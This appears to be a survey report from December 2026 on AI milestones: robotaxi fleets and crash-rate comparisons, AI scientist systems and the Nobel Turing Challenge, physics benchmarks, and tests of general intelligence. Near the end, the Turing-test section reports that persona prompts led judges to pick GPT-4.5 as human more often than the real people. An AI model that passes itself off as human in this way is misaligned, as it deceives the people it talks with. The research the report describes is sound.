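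The first edition of SAE's standard set the challenge of driving without a human in all conditions. SAE International's *J3016* (2016) dates that edition to January 2014, which makes the challenge almost 13 years old. This is the best date for "all conditions" because McCarthy's essay doesn't mention snow or rain, and Reddy's accident-avoiding car, from 1988, was mainly a safety goal.

Waymo's taxis already do most of what McCarthy asked for, within the areas they serve. One difference is that McCarthy imagined a car people could buy. Tesla says customers may receive its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, by the end of 2026. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) points out that they couldn't use it yet.

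### The fleets in late 2026

Waymo has the best-documented fleet. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that it operated about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 US metropolitan areas in October. Its total of 271.3 million driverless miles by June covers only five of those areas, so the actual total is somewhat higher. State data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September. The vehicles drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

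Darkness is no longer much of a restriction. Overnight driving makes up about four times as large a share of Waymo's miles as it does of an average person's. Waymo began taking the public on motorways only in November 2025, and it still has too few motorway miles to compare its crash rate there with that of human drivers.

Snow is a larger gap, but that may change this winter. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September. Denver usually gets more than a metre of snow a year, though Waymo had only a few dozen cars there at the start. Waymo should encounter plenty of heavy rain in its Florida cities, but the published safety comparison doesn't separate wet roads from dry ones.

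Tesla started later and has far fewer miles. Its service opened in Austin in June 2025, at first only to invited passengers and with an employee in the car (Fortune, 2025). The Austin fleet did not appear to be running without supervision until August 2026, according to Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). On 2 November, Fort Worth became the seventh city where the service runs without safety staff, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). Later that month, Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* also listed San Antonio. Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still have a supervising driver.

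Tesla's mileage is harder to establish. James (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that the fleet's unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 in late July to over a million by 3 September. On 2 December the company announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether that included supervised driving. It probably did, because otherwise the fleet would have gone from about 16,000 unsupervised miles a day in August to an average of about 100,000 a day afterwards.

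Amazon's Zoox has carried passengers in Las Vegas since September 2025 but does not publish its mileage. In China, Baidu reported in November 2025 that its taxis had driven more than 140 million kilometres (87 million miles) with nobody at the wheel and were providing about 250,000 driverless rides a week. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis there. Baidu's figures are now a year old, and nobody seems to have published an independent comparison of these fleets with Chinese drivers.

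### What remote staff do

Waymo's cars can contact a person for help in confusing situations. SAE calls this *remote assistance* and distinguishes it from *remote driving*, in which the person operates the car in real time. The chair of the committee responsible for the standard told SAE International (2021) that adding these terms was one of the more important changes in the latest version.

SAE allows remote assistance even at Level 5, so a car could reach that level and still depend on people in a control room. But a system that needs a remote person to take over after a failure is only Level 3.

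Outsiders cannot easily check how much the staff do. In federal crash reports, Waymo lists no operator for its driverless cars, while Cruise, a rival that has since closed, listed a remote one. Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that if only cars with no listed operator are counted as driverless, the reports include 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined.

### How crash rates compare with human drivers'

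When Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, it counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward, because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

The result for serious injuries doesn't need this adjustment. Waymo's cars had three crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody, while average drivers would have had about 58. Because there were only three, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. Waymo leaves out cases for which it couldn't get a police report in time, so the count may rise slightly.

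| Crashes with any injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes, and other drivers probably cause most of them. In the more severe rear-end crashes of all US operators, Jang found that driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead only about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, whereas for human-driven cars the two numbers are equal. Jang found no sign, in how the cars were moving at impact, that the driverless cars were being hit because they braked abruptly.

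IIHS used a stricter definition of a crash. It reviewed 736 reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 22% describing crashes that a reasonable person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be about 59% to 75%. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. Waymo reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but that figure counts only injury crashes and includes later years.

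The reinsurance company Swiss Re found similar reductions in insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the company's study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with people driving the latest cars, so Waymo's advantage doesn't come mainly from newer vehicles.

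There are several objections to these comparisons:

- **Empty cars.** A car with nobody in it can't injure its occupants. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car, and that this explains about 42% of the gap in how often crashes cause injuries. But Waymo also has 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deploys, and airbags deploy in empty cars too. Occupancy therefore can't explain most of the reduction.
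- **Time of day.** Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) matched 127 million miles by place, day and hour. Waymo's cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than people would have had, 53% of them between 8 pm and 4 am. Human crash rates after midnight are two to six times the average, so a comparison that ignores the hour understates Waymo's advantage.
- **Roads and weather.** Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. Comparing them with people in the same places deals with part of this. But a company can pause its service during a storm, while the human average includes everybody who drove through it.
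- **A low standard.** Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than people is still not safe enough. This is a reasonable view about road policy, but Level 5 asks only for what a typical driver can manage.

Taken together, the studies are strong evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers on city streets in mild weather.

### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

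A standard calculation gives the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show that it is safer than people. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in m miles is e^(−rm). To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, that chance must be at most 5%:

e^(−rm) = 0.05, so m = ln 20 ÷ r ≈ 3.00 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published this figure in 2016, using the American death rate for 2013. McCarthy had reached almost the same answer decades earlier. He wanted the automatic chauffeur to be five times as safe as a person and estimated that proving it would take 25,000 car-years of testing, or 250 million miles at 10,000 miles a year. American drivers then had about five deaths per 100 million miles, so his target was about one, which is close to the rate for human drivers now.

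Waymo must have passed 275 million miles in July 2026, but the calculation doesn't apply because its cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist died after running into the back of a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona. The Waymo cars don't seem to have caused either crash, but the national rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so leaving these out would make the comparison unfair.

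One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the fleet drives 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it would reach the required distance around the end of 2027 if there were no more deaths.

The national rate is also a crude benchmark. Waymo found that drivers on surface streets in Memphis are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as those in Boston, and that the national average is about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's. To show that it is at least as safe as human drivers, a fleet without any deaths would therefore need to drive about 825 million miles in a city like Boston but about 92 million in one like Memphis.

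Simulation is quicker than testing on roads. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but Waymo ran the test itself, and the simulated drivers could not react in all the ways that people do.

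### Failures in unusual situations

Level 5 also requires a car to cope with rare situations, and several failures have involved ones that most drivers would understand at once.

Austin's school district counted about 20 times in late 2025 when Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Some of these happened after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them. In December 2025 the company recalled about 3,000 cars, which meant another software update. Earlier recalls followed collisions with a towed pickup truck, a telephone pole, and gates and chains. A software recall can fix the same fault in every car within days, which is impossible with human drivers, but each of these recalls addressed a situation that years of testing had missed.

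A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a different weakness, the reliance on remote staff. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But some cars asked remote staff for confirmation, and the requests came in faster than people could answer them. Cars stopped in the road, and Waymo suspended the service. Remote assistance works well when problems are rare and scattered, but a blackout or a snowstorm affects the whole fleet at once.

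Driverless cars can also obstruct emergency responders. The Verge Today reports that a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. It adds that such delays rarely appear in federal crash data, so a fleet could have an excellent safety record and still get in the way of rescuers. McCarthy had expected emergencies to be difficult and thought the police would need a digital system to direct driverless cars.

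The worst case came in October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is usually safe after a crash, but the car had not recognised that she was underneath it. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors ended the taxi project in December 2024.

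SAE lets a Level 5 car stop at a flooded road, but the car first has to recognise that the water is too deep. People often misjudge this too, so the fair comparison is with a typical driver.

### Promised dates and what happened

Forecasts in this field have usually been too early, even when they concerned something easier than Level 5.

| Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Google's Sergey Brin: ordinary people will ride in driverless cars within five years | Public driverless rides began in Phoenix in 2020 |
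| 2016 | Ford: a large Level 4 taxi fleet in 2021 | Ford stopped funding its driverless-car venture in 2022 |
| 2019 | Tesla's Elon Musk: a million cars that need no attention in 2020 | No such cars in 2020 |
| 2020 | Musk: Level 5 in 2021 | Tesla's cars stayed at Level 2 |

The roboticist Rodney Brooks recorded the 2019 promise at the time as an example of forecasts he had long doubted. Comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance software, offered Musk a $10,000 bet on Level 5 at the end of 2020, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Autopilot vs Openpilot* (2021). Musk replied with a different claim, that Tesla's system would be much safer than an average driver that year. Tesla later backtracked on the Level 5 date, according to The Robot Report.

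These forecasts came from people with products to sell, so they are poor evidence of what disinterested experts believed. McCarthy was more careful in his essay. He estimated how quickly computers would become cheaper and more reliable, but called the time needed for the driving software "very difficult to predict".

A more useful forecast is the bet between the programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood. According to Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Carmack wins if cars that meet SAE Level 5 are commercially available to passengers in any of the ten most populous US cities by 1 January 2030. The cars must do all the driving, with no human attention during the trip, in all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies. The loser gives $10,000, perhaps adjusted for inflation, to a charity of the winner's choice.

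Waymo already sells rides in six of those ten cities: Los Angeles, Houston, Phoenix, San Antonio, San Diego and Dallas. Only the Level 5 condition is unmet, and people may disagree about its wording. A taxi that could drive through any weather in Houston but couldn't leave the city would fit the intent of "in major cities", but would still be Level 4. It is also unclear whether "zero human attention" rules out remote staff. Atwood will probably win on the strict reading, since just over three years remain and no company seems close to removing every limit on where its cars can drive.

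### Whether wider domains lead to all conditions

Driverless mileage shows the clearest trend:

| Date | Waymo's total driverless miles |
|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 1 million |
| Late 2023 | 7.1 million |
| June 2024 | 22.2 million |
| September 2025 | 127 million |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million |
| March 2026 | Over 220 million |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million |

The first figure comes from Waymo (2023), and the next three come from The Verge Today and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Growth seems to have slowed in 2026, from several-fold a year to a fairly steady 50 million miles a quarter. But the total leaves out Miami, Dallas and other new cities, so the slowdown may not be real. More miles in the same places are also weak evidence that a car can handle new places.

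Service area is a better measure of breadth. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg estimates that add up to about 3,900 square kilometres for twelve of Waymo's areas in September. In October the company added nearly 250 square miles, or about 650 square kilometres, in five places within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Together these areas cover about 0.05% of US land. The area would have to double eleven times to cover the whole country, though far fewer doublings would reach most of the places where people live.

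Weather is the condition that most clearly separates Level 4 from Level 5, but it has no comparable measure of progress. Companies don't publish how many hours they suspend service for storms or what share of snowy days their cars can work through.

One reason to expect wider domains to lead to all conditions is that they already include dense traffic, night driving and motorways, each of which was once excluded. Safety has also held up as the fleet has grown. Waymo's reduction in serious-injury crashes was 92% in its 170-million-mile update, 94% at 220 million miles and 95% at 271 million. These figures are cumulative, so a small recent decline in safety might not show, but a large one probably would. If the software needs less adjustment in each new city, the remaining conditions could be added quickly.

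The case against is that each new place still takes preparation. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that Waymo's plan for its first German city, announced in August, began with mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel. Relying on maps doesn't rule out Level 5, since SAE's own example of a Level 5 car needs only to handle mapped roads, but somebody would have to map millions of miles of road and keep the maps current. Companies have little reason to do so, because a taxi on an empty mountain road in January earns almost nothing. SAE acknowledges that business decisions, as well as technology, can limit a domain, so Level 5 might stay unmet for years after it became technically possible.

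Tesla's approach could avoid some of this work. The driver-assistance system in its private cars already operates on most American roads, but a person has to supervise it. Waymo has shown that its cars can drive safely without supervision in limited areas, but no company has yet shown this across most American roads.

Wider domains will probably cover most city trips well before they cover all conditions. Testing cars on a random sample of the trips people make, in whatever weather they make them, would be the quickest way to find out how much is left. Completing 3,000 such trips in a row without human help would show, with 95% confidence, that a car could manage more than 99.9% of them. This would take far less driving than the hundreds of millions of miles needed to measure deaths. Even at 99.9%, someone who made two or three trips a day would get stranded about once a year.

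## The Nobel Turing Challenge and reports of discoveries by AI

Hiroaki Kitano, who helped found RoboCup, has also challenged researchers to build an AI that can win a Nobel Prize by 2050. As of 6 December 2026, no AI has done so. AI systems have found possible new uses for existing drugs and new facts about yeast, but none of these findings seems close to deserving a Nobel Prize, and people nearly always chose what the systems studied.

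### What Kitano asked for

Kitano has published two versions of the challenge. *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond* (Kitano, 2016) proposed an AI system that could make discoveries in biomedical science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and set no deadline. *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) added a 2050 deadline, extended the challenge beyond biomedicine and required the AI to work autonomously. As of 2026, the first version has stood for 10 years and the second for 5.

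The 2021 version has two parts. The AI must do research with a high degree of autonomy and make discoveries "at scale", so a single discovery would not be enough. It must also choose its research topics strategically and explain to others how it reached its results and why they matter. Kitano asks whether such a machine could pass the *Feigenbaum test*, in which expert judges try to tell a machine from a human specialist, but doesn't clearly require this.

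It is also unclear what would count as success. Kitano describes the Nobel Prize as only a symbol for the level of discovery he means. But he would consider the challenge "practically achieved" once the Nobel committee has to worry about mistaking an AI for a human candidate. That could happen if a developer published an AI's work under an invented name. Kitano compares this to Bitcoin, whose inventor is known only by a pseudonym. The most practical criterion is probably the discovery itself, together with a record of what humans contributed to it.

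Many scientists have asked Kitano whether an AI could have the intuition to ask the right questions. He answers that this matters mainly because people have limited time and money. An AI that could test hypotheses cheaply enough could work through vast numbers of them, including unpromising ones, much as chess programs search through moves. But Kitano admits that science has no fixed set of possible moves, and that testing a hypothesis often takes an experiment. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) similarly contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution can cost almost nothing, with biomedicine, where every test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. This probably helps explain why AI settled famous conjectures in 2026 but made no comparable discovery in biology.

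### The five steps of a discovery

Dividing a discovery into five steps makes it easier to see how much of it a system did. The steps are choosing the question, forming a hypothesis, designing and running an experiment, interpreting the result, and convincing other scientists.

In work published in 2009, a robot called Adam did the middle three steps by itself. Ross King's team had built it at Aberystwyth University in Wales to study enzymes in baker's yeast that nobody had matched to a gene. Adam worked out which genes might be responsible, grew yeast strains with those genes missing, and used the results to revise its hypotheses and choose the next experiments. King's team confirmed Adam's conclusions by hand, and R&D World described them as "simple but new" knowledge.

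King (2024) calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Kitano calls it automated but not autonomous, because people chose the problem and designed the whole procedure. They disagree mainly about whether it matters who chose the problem, and it clearly does for Kitano's challenge.

### AI scientists in 2025 and 2026

Adam could only form the kinds of hypotheses its designers had planned for. Language models have removed much of that restriction. Co-Scientist, which Google announced in February 2025, starts from a scientist's description of a research goal. Several agents running on Google's Gemini model then propose hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in a tournament and refine them.

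*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, by Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), reports that the system helped to identify existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and that some of these drugs worked on cells in the laboratory. Co-Scientist also proposed an explanation for how some bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics, which matched one that researchers at Imperial College London had found but not yet published. This was a good test of the system's ability to generate hypotheses, but it was not a new discovery.

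A Stanford laboratory used Co-Scientist to look for drugs against liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. According to *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, two of the three types of drug it recommended had a significant effect in laboratory tests. The system also guided the design of those tests, but people carried them out.

Robin, from the non-profit research organisation FutureHouse, also interpreted experimental results. People asked it for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping cells in the retina to clear away debris and listed drugs that might do this. After people tested some of them, Robin analysed the data and proposed more. One of these was ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, which increased the cells' ability to clear debris.

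Clinical Laboratory International reports a commentator's objection that the successful hypotheses from Robin and Co-Scientist mostly recombine facts already in the literature. That is fair, but it doesn't rule out a major discovery, because, as Kitano points out, many groundbreaking discoveries came from connecting ideas that seemed unrelated. A stronger objection is that these are early results in cells, and most drugs that look promising at this stage never reach patients. Robin's developers say its suggestions still need the usual preclinical and clinical tests.

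The most complete recent example of an automated laboratory is King's newest system, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, describe how it works:

1. A program searches about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns and links them to measurements of amino acids. This produced 1,933 hypotheses.
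2. The system ranks the hypotheses using earlier experimental data.
3. A language model designs an experiment for each selected hypothesis, within the limits of the equipment.
4. Robots grow the yeast, add the chemicals and prepare samples for chemical analysis.
5. Software analyses the results, which can lead to new hypotheses.

People prepared solutions, sometimes moved plates or files between machines, and checked that the proposed experiments were safe.

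The system evaluated nine hypotheses. In three cases, the yeast responded in the predicted direction and a comparison substance did not have the same effect. For example, the amino acid arginine barely slowed yeast growth by itself but made caffeine considerably more harmful to the yeast. Three other results were inconclusive, and at least two clearly contradicted the prediction. The system had formed one of the three successful hypotheses after an earlier experiment, correctly predicting that aminoadipate would partly protect yeast from formic acid.

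Two other systems do no laboratory work. Kosmos, which the company Edison Scientific released in November 2025, takes a dataset and a research objective from a person, then reads papers and analyses the data for up to 12 hours. Its developers reported seven findings, of which three reproduced results people had already obtained and four were, in the developers' view, new. Scientists who checked a sample of statements from its reports judged 79% of them accurate, but only 58% of those that interpreted the results.

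Sakana AI's AI Scientist does research on machine learning, where the experiments are computer programs. In 2025, Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One, which reported a negative result, scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it as planned. The system wrote the whole paper, but people chose the workshop and which papers to submit. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does.

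The table shows who did most of the work at each step:

| System | Question | Hypothesis | Experiment | Interpretation | Convincing others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 2009 | People | AI | AI | AI | People |
| Co-Scientist, 2025 | People | AI | People | People | People |
| Robin, 2025 | People | AI | AI designed, people ran | AI | People |
| Kosmos, 2025 | People | AI | None, existing data | AI | People |
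| AI Scientist, 2025 | Shared | AI | AI, on computers | AI | Shared |
| Chalmers system, 2026 | People | AI | AI, with some help | AI | People |

The range of subjects is much wider than it was with Adam, but people still do most of the first and last steps. King expects this to continue for now. In *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), he says that human scientists remain essential for setting research priorities and interpreting the wider significance of results.

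### How many findings outsiders have confirmed

Several systems have produced findings that seem to be new, but cases in which an unconnected laboratory repeated the experiment are much harder to find. The Stanford study comes closest because a laboratory outside Google tested the suggestions, but that was the first test of them rather than a repetition. Nobody seems to have repeated the Chalmers experiments yet.

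Other reports have the same limitation. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey, describes OriGene, a system that proposed one new drug target for liver cancer and another for colorectal cancer. Experiments on patient material supported both. This is better evidence than a plausible argument from the literature, but the targets are still far from yielding a treatment. Zitnik concludes that AI systems have produced some confirmed findings, but that evidence for the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is "still often anecdotal".

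Experiments may soon become easier for AI systems to run. Béchard reports in *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that Ginkgo Bioworks now lets researchers send experiments to its robotic laboratory for as little as $39 per run. Kitano cites an estimate that commercially available robots could automate 86 to 89% of the experimental procedures in a sample of 1,628 biomedical papers. Cheap robotic experiments would also make it easier for outsiders to check an AI's findings.

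### Why the 2024 Nobel Prizes do not meet the challenge

Two of the 2024 Nobel Prizes were for work on AI. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the physics prize for discoveries and inventions that "enable machine learning with artificial neural networks", according to the citation quoted in Grossberg's *Neural network models of autonomous adaptive intelligence and artificial general intelligence*. The laureates had helped to invent the technology, and no AI had made the discoveries.

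The chemistry prize comes closer to recognizing a discovery by AI. Half went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, who developed AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The other half went to David Baker for designing proteins. *Editor's view*, a journal editorial, treats AlphaFold as a case in which AI "rather than human scientists" began to uncover truths about nature.

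AlphaFold did only part of the work of discovery. Biologists had been working on protein structure for decades, and people chose the problem, designed the network and decided how to train and test it. AlphaFold then did something like the hypothesis step of research millions of times, extremely well. It did not choose which proteins mattered, run experiments or work out what a structure meant for a disease. AlphaFold arguably fits the loosest reading of Kitano's 2016 wording, an AI system whose discoveries are worthy of a Nobel Prize, but Kitano was already describing a system that would test its own hypotheses and build on the results.

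### TheoPhysEval and the limits of well-posed problems

AI has become extremely good at one part of theoretical physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists, without hints. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less without AI, and a physicist from a neighbouring field considerably longer.

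In one problem, the agent had to find the *Page time* of a certain kind of black hole, roughly when the entropy of its radiation stops rising. A published paper had done this in five dimensions, and the problem asked for the answer in four. The agent had to find the paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to do the same. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer.

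| Agent's model | Correct with web search | Correct without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

Astra answered 49 problems correctly, at a cost of about $2.30 per problem attempted. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but they checked with the specialists and found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The one problem that Astra failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other agent solved it either. Web search made only a small difference, which suggests that the models have memorised much of the physics literature.

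Each agent took the test only once, so small differences between scores mean little. The problems were also deliberately limited to what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" research, in which known methods are enough to extend a known result. They asked contributors to publish any important results instead of submitting them.

Before reaching such a calculation, a physicist has to build a theory, find an interesting question about it and make that question solvable. In the five-step scheme, TheoPhysEval covers roughly the third step, with a calculation in place of an experiment. Chandra and colleagues found from their own experience that agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard. When asked for new problems, agents tended to focus on details that people would find uninteresting. The researchers could not measure either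 weakness and accept that others may have had different experiences.

They also note that autonomous agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. One could still come soon, since AI went from doing well on mathematics tests to proving famous conjectures within about a year. But a new physical theory usually needs experimental support as well as a correct calculation, and getting that support can take decades.

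### Whether other tests show a trend

AI has improved at calculation. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* reported in February 2025 that AI models still failed most of its research-level problems. Twenty months later, Astra answered almost every question on TheoPhysEval. These results don't count as a trend in this report, because the two tests use different problems and TheoPhysEval gives agents more tools. But Chandra and colleagues thought their problems were harder on average than those in earlier collections, so the improvement is very probably real.

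Some newer tests cover more of the research process. *PHYRD* (2026) tests models on reproducing and extending published physics papers. On 29 tasks in its "Discover" category, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 140 of 153 points, a high score for a model that is no longer the strongest, and Qwen3.7-Max earned 97. However, the models did not have to find subjects worth a paper, because someone had already chosen them.

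*FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on physics research from start to finish. At GPT-6 Astra's highest setting, each run took an average of 1.7 hours and cost $27. Zitnik argues that biomedical discovery will require systems that can reason over days to months, so tests this short may miss problems that appear only in longer projects.

Two other benchmarks could become useful measures. *NatureBench* (2026) tests whether coding agents can match the best results published in *Nature* and its sister journals, and *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests AI scientists in simulated versions of real laboratories. All four tests are too new to show a trend, and none directly measures whether an AI can choose a question that turns out to be important. A yearly count of AI findings confirmed by outside laboratories that also recorded who did each step would be more informative, but nobody seems to keep one.

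### Why a success could go unrecognised

An AI that made a Nobel-level discovery might not get credit for it. In practice, the science prizes go only to people, at most three per prize, while the peace prize can also go to organisations. A committee that wanted to reward an AI's discovery would probably choose the people who built or used the system. 孙 (2026), in *首届AI赋能科学发现奖揭晓 全球四位科研人员获奖*, reports that a newer prize, the first AI for Discovery Award, went to four researchers who had used AI in their work, with $10,000 for each.

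Scientists may also continue to see AI as a tool. Two winners of the 2026 medicine prize said AI could lead to discoveries if researchers used it that way and did not rely on it entirely, according to Digital Journal's *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates* (2026). Kitano expected the people who run an AI scientist to keep the rights to its discoveries, because they decide to run it and are responsible for the outcome. He doubted that any system could be completely autonomous, because its owner's intentions would always influence it to some degree.

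Nobel Prizes also tend to come long after the discovery. Kitano uses two prizewinning discoveries as examples of research that an AI might one day do. Shinya Yamanaka won in 2012, six years after showing how to turn ordinary mouse cells into stem cells. The discoverers of plastics that conduct electricity published in 1977 and won in 2000. To win by 2050, an AI would have to make its discovery by 2044 if the committee recognised it as quickly as Yamanaka's, or by 2027 if recognition took as long as it did for conducting plastics.

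## Tests proposed for human-level general intelligence

Some tests aim to measure general intelligence, roughly the ability to do as wide a range of things as a person can. A Nobel-level discovery would instead show that a machine was extraordinarily good at one kind of work. The coffee test and ARC-AGI were both originally meant to test general intelligence, and the table lists eight more such tests.

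| Test | Set in | Age in years | To pass, a machine must | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | 1950 | 76 | Pass for a person in typed conversation | Met in short trials, otherwise disputed |
| Kurzweil and Kapor's wager | 2002 | 24 | Do the same in two-hour interviews, by the end of 2029 | Unmet |
| Nilsson's employment test | 2005 | About 21 | Do the jobs that people do | Unmet |
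| Goertzel's robot college student | 2012 | 14 | Take classes and earn a degree | Unmet |
| Marcus's five tasks | 2022 | 4 | Do three of the five by the end of 2029 | Disputed |
| Suleyman's business test | 2023 | 3 | Turn $100,000 into $1 million | Unmet |
| Marcus and Brundage's wager | 2024 | 1 | Do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Unmet |
| Hendrycks's AGI score | 2025 | 1 | Score 100% across ten abilities | Unmet |

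### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to be worth discussing and replaced it with one based on a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

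Researchers now usually run a simpler version, in which a judge talks to one person and one machine and has to pick the person. If judges can't tell the two apart, they pick the machine half the time. Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He offered this only as a forecast, though people often treat it as the pass mark.

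Turing's forecast was too early by more than twenty years. From the 1990s, programs tried to fool expert judges in an annual contest, the Loebner Prize. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), the organisers never awarded the grand prize and ended the contest in 2020. In 2023, players of an online game called "Human or Not?" recognised a bot only 60% of the time after a brief chat, below the 70% in Turing's forecast.

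*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes the best-known trials. Jones and Bergen recruited 284 people, some students and the rest paid online participants. Each judge had five minutes to chat with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen. Some models received a *persona prompt*, an instruction to act like an introverted young person who knew internet slang. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports a later fifteen-minute round with 205 new people.

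| Program | Chosen as human, 5 minutes, no persona | 5 minutes, persona | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 59% (persona) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 38% | 56% | 56% (persona) |
| GPT-4o | 21% | – | – |
| ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot | 23% | – | 17% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat both of Turing's marks. Judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, which is odd because a perfect imitation would be picked only 50% of the time. The judges must have had a mistaken idea of how people write, and GPT-4.5 matched that idea better than the people did. They tended to pick whoever made small typing errors or didn't know something.

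Benjamin Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the Turing test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and he doubts that Turing had such humanlike traits in mind. But Turing may have expected some of them. In one of his sample exchanges, the respondent refuses to write a sonnet, then takes 30 seconds to add two numbers and gets the answer wrong by 100.

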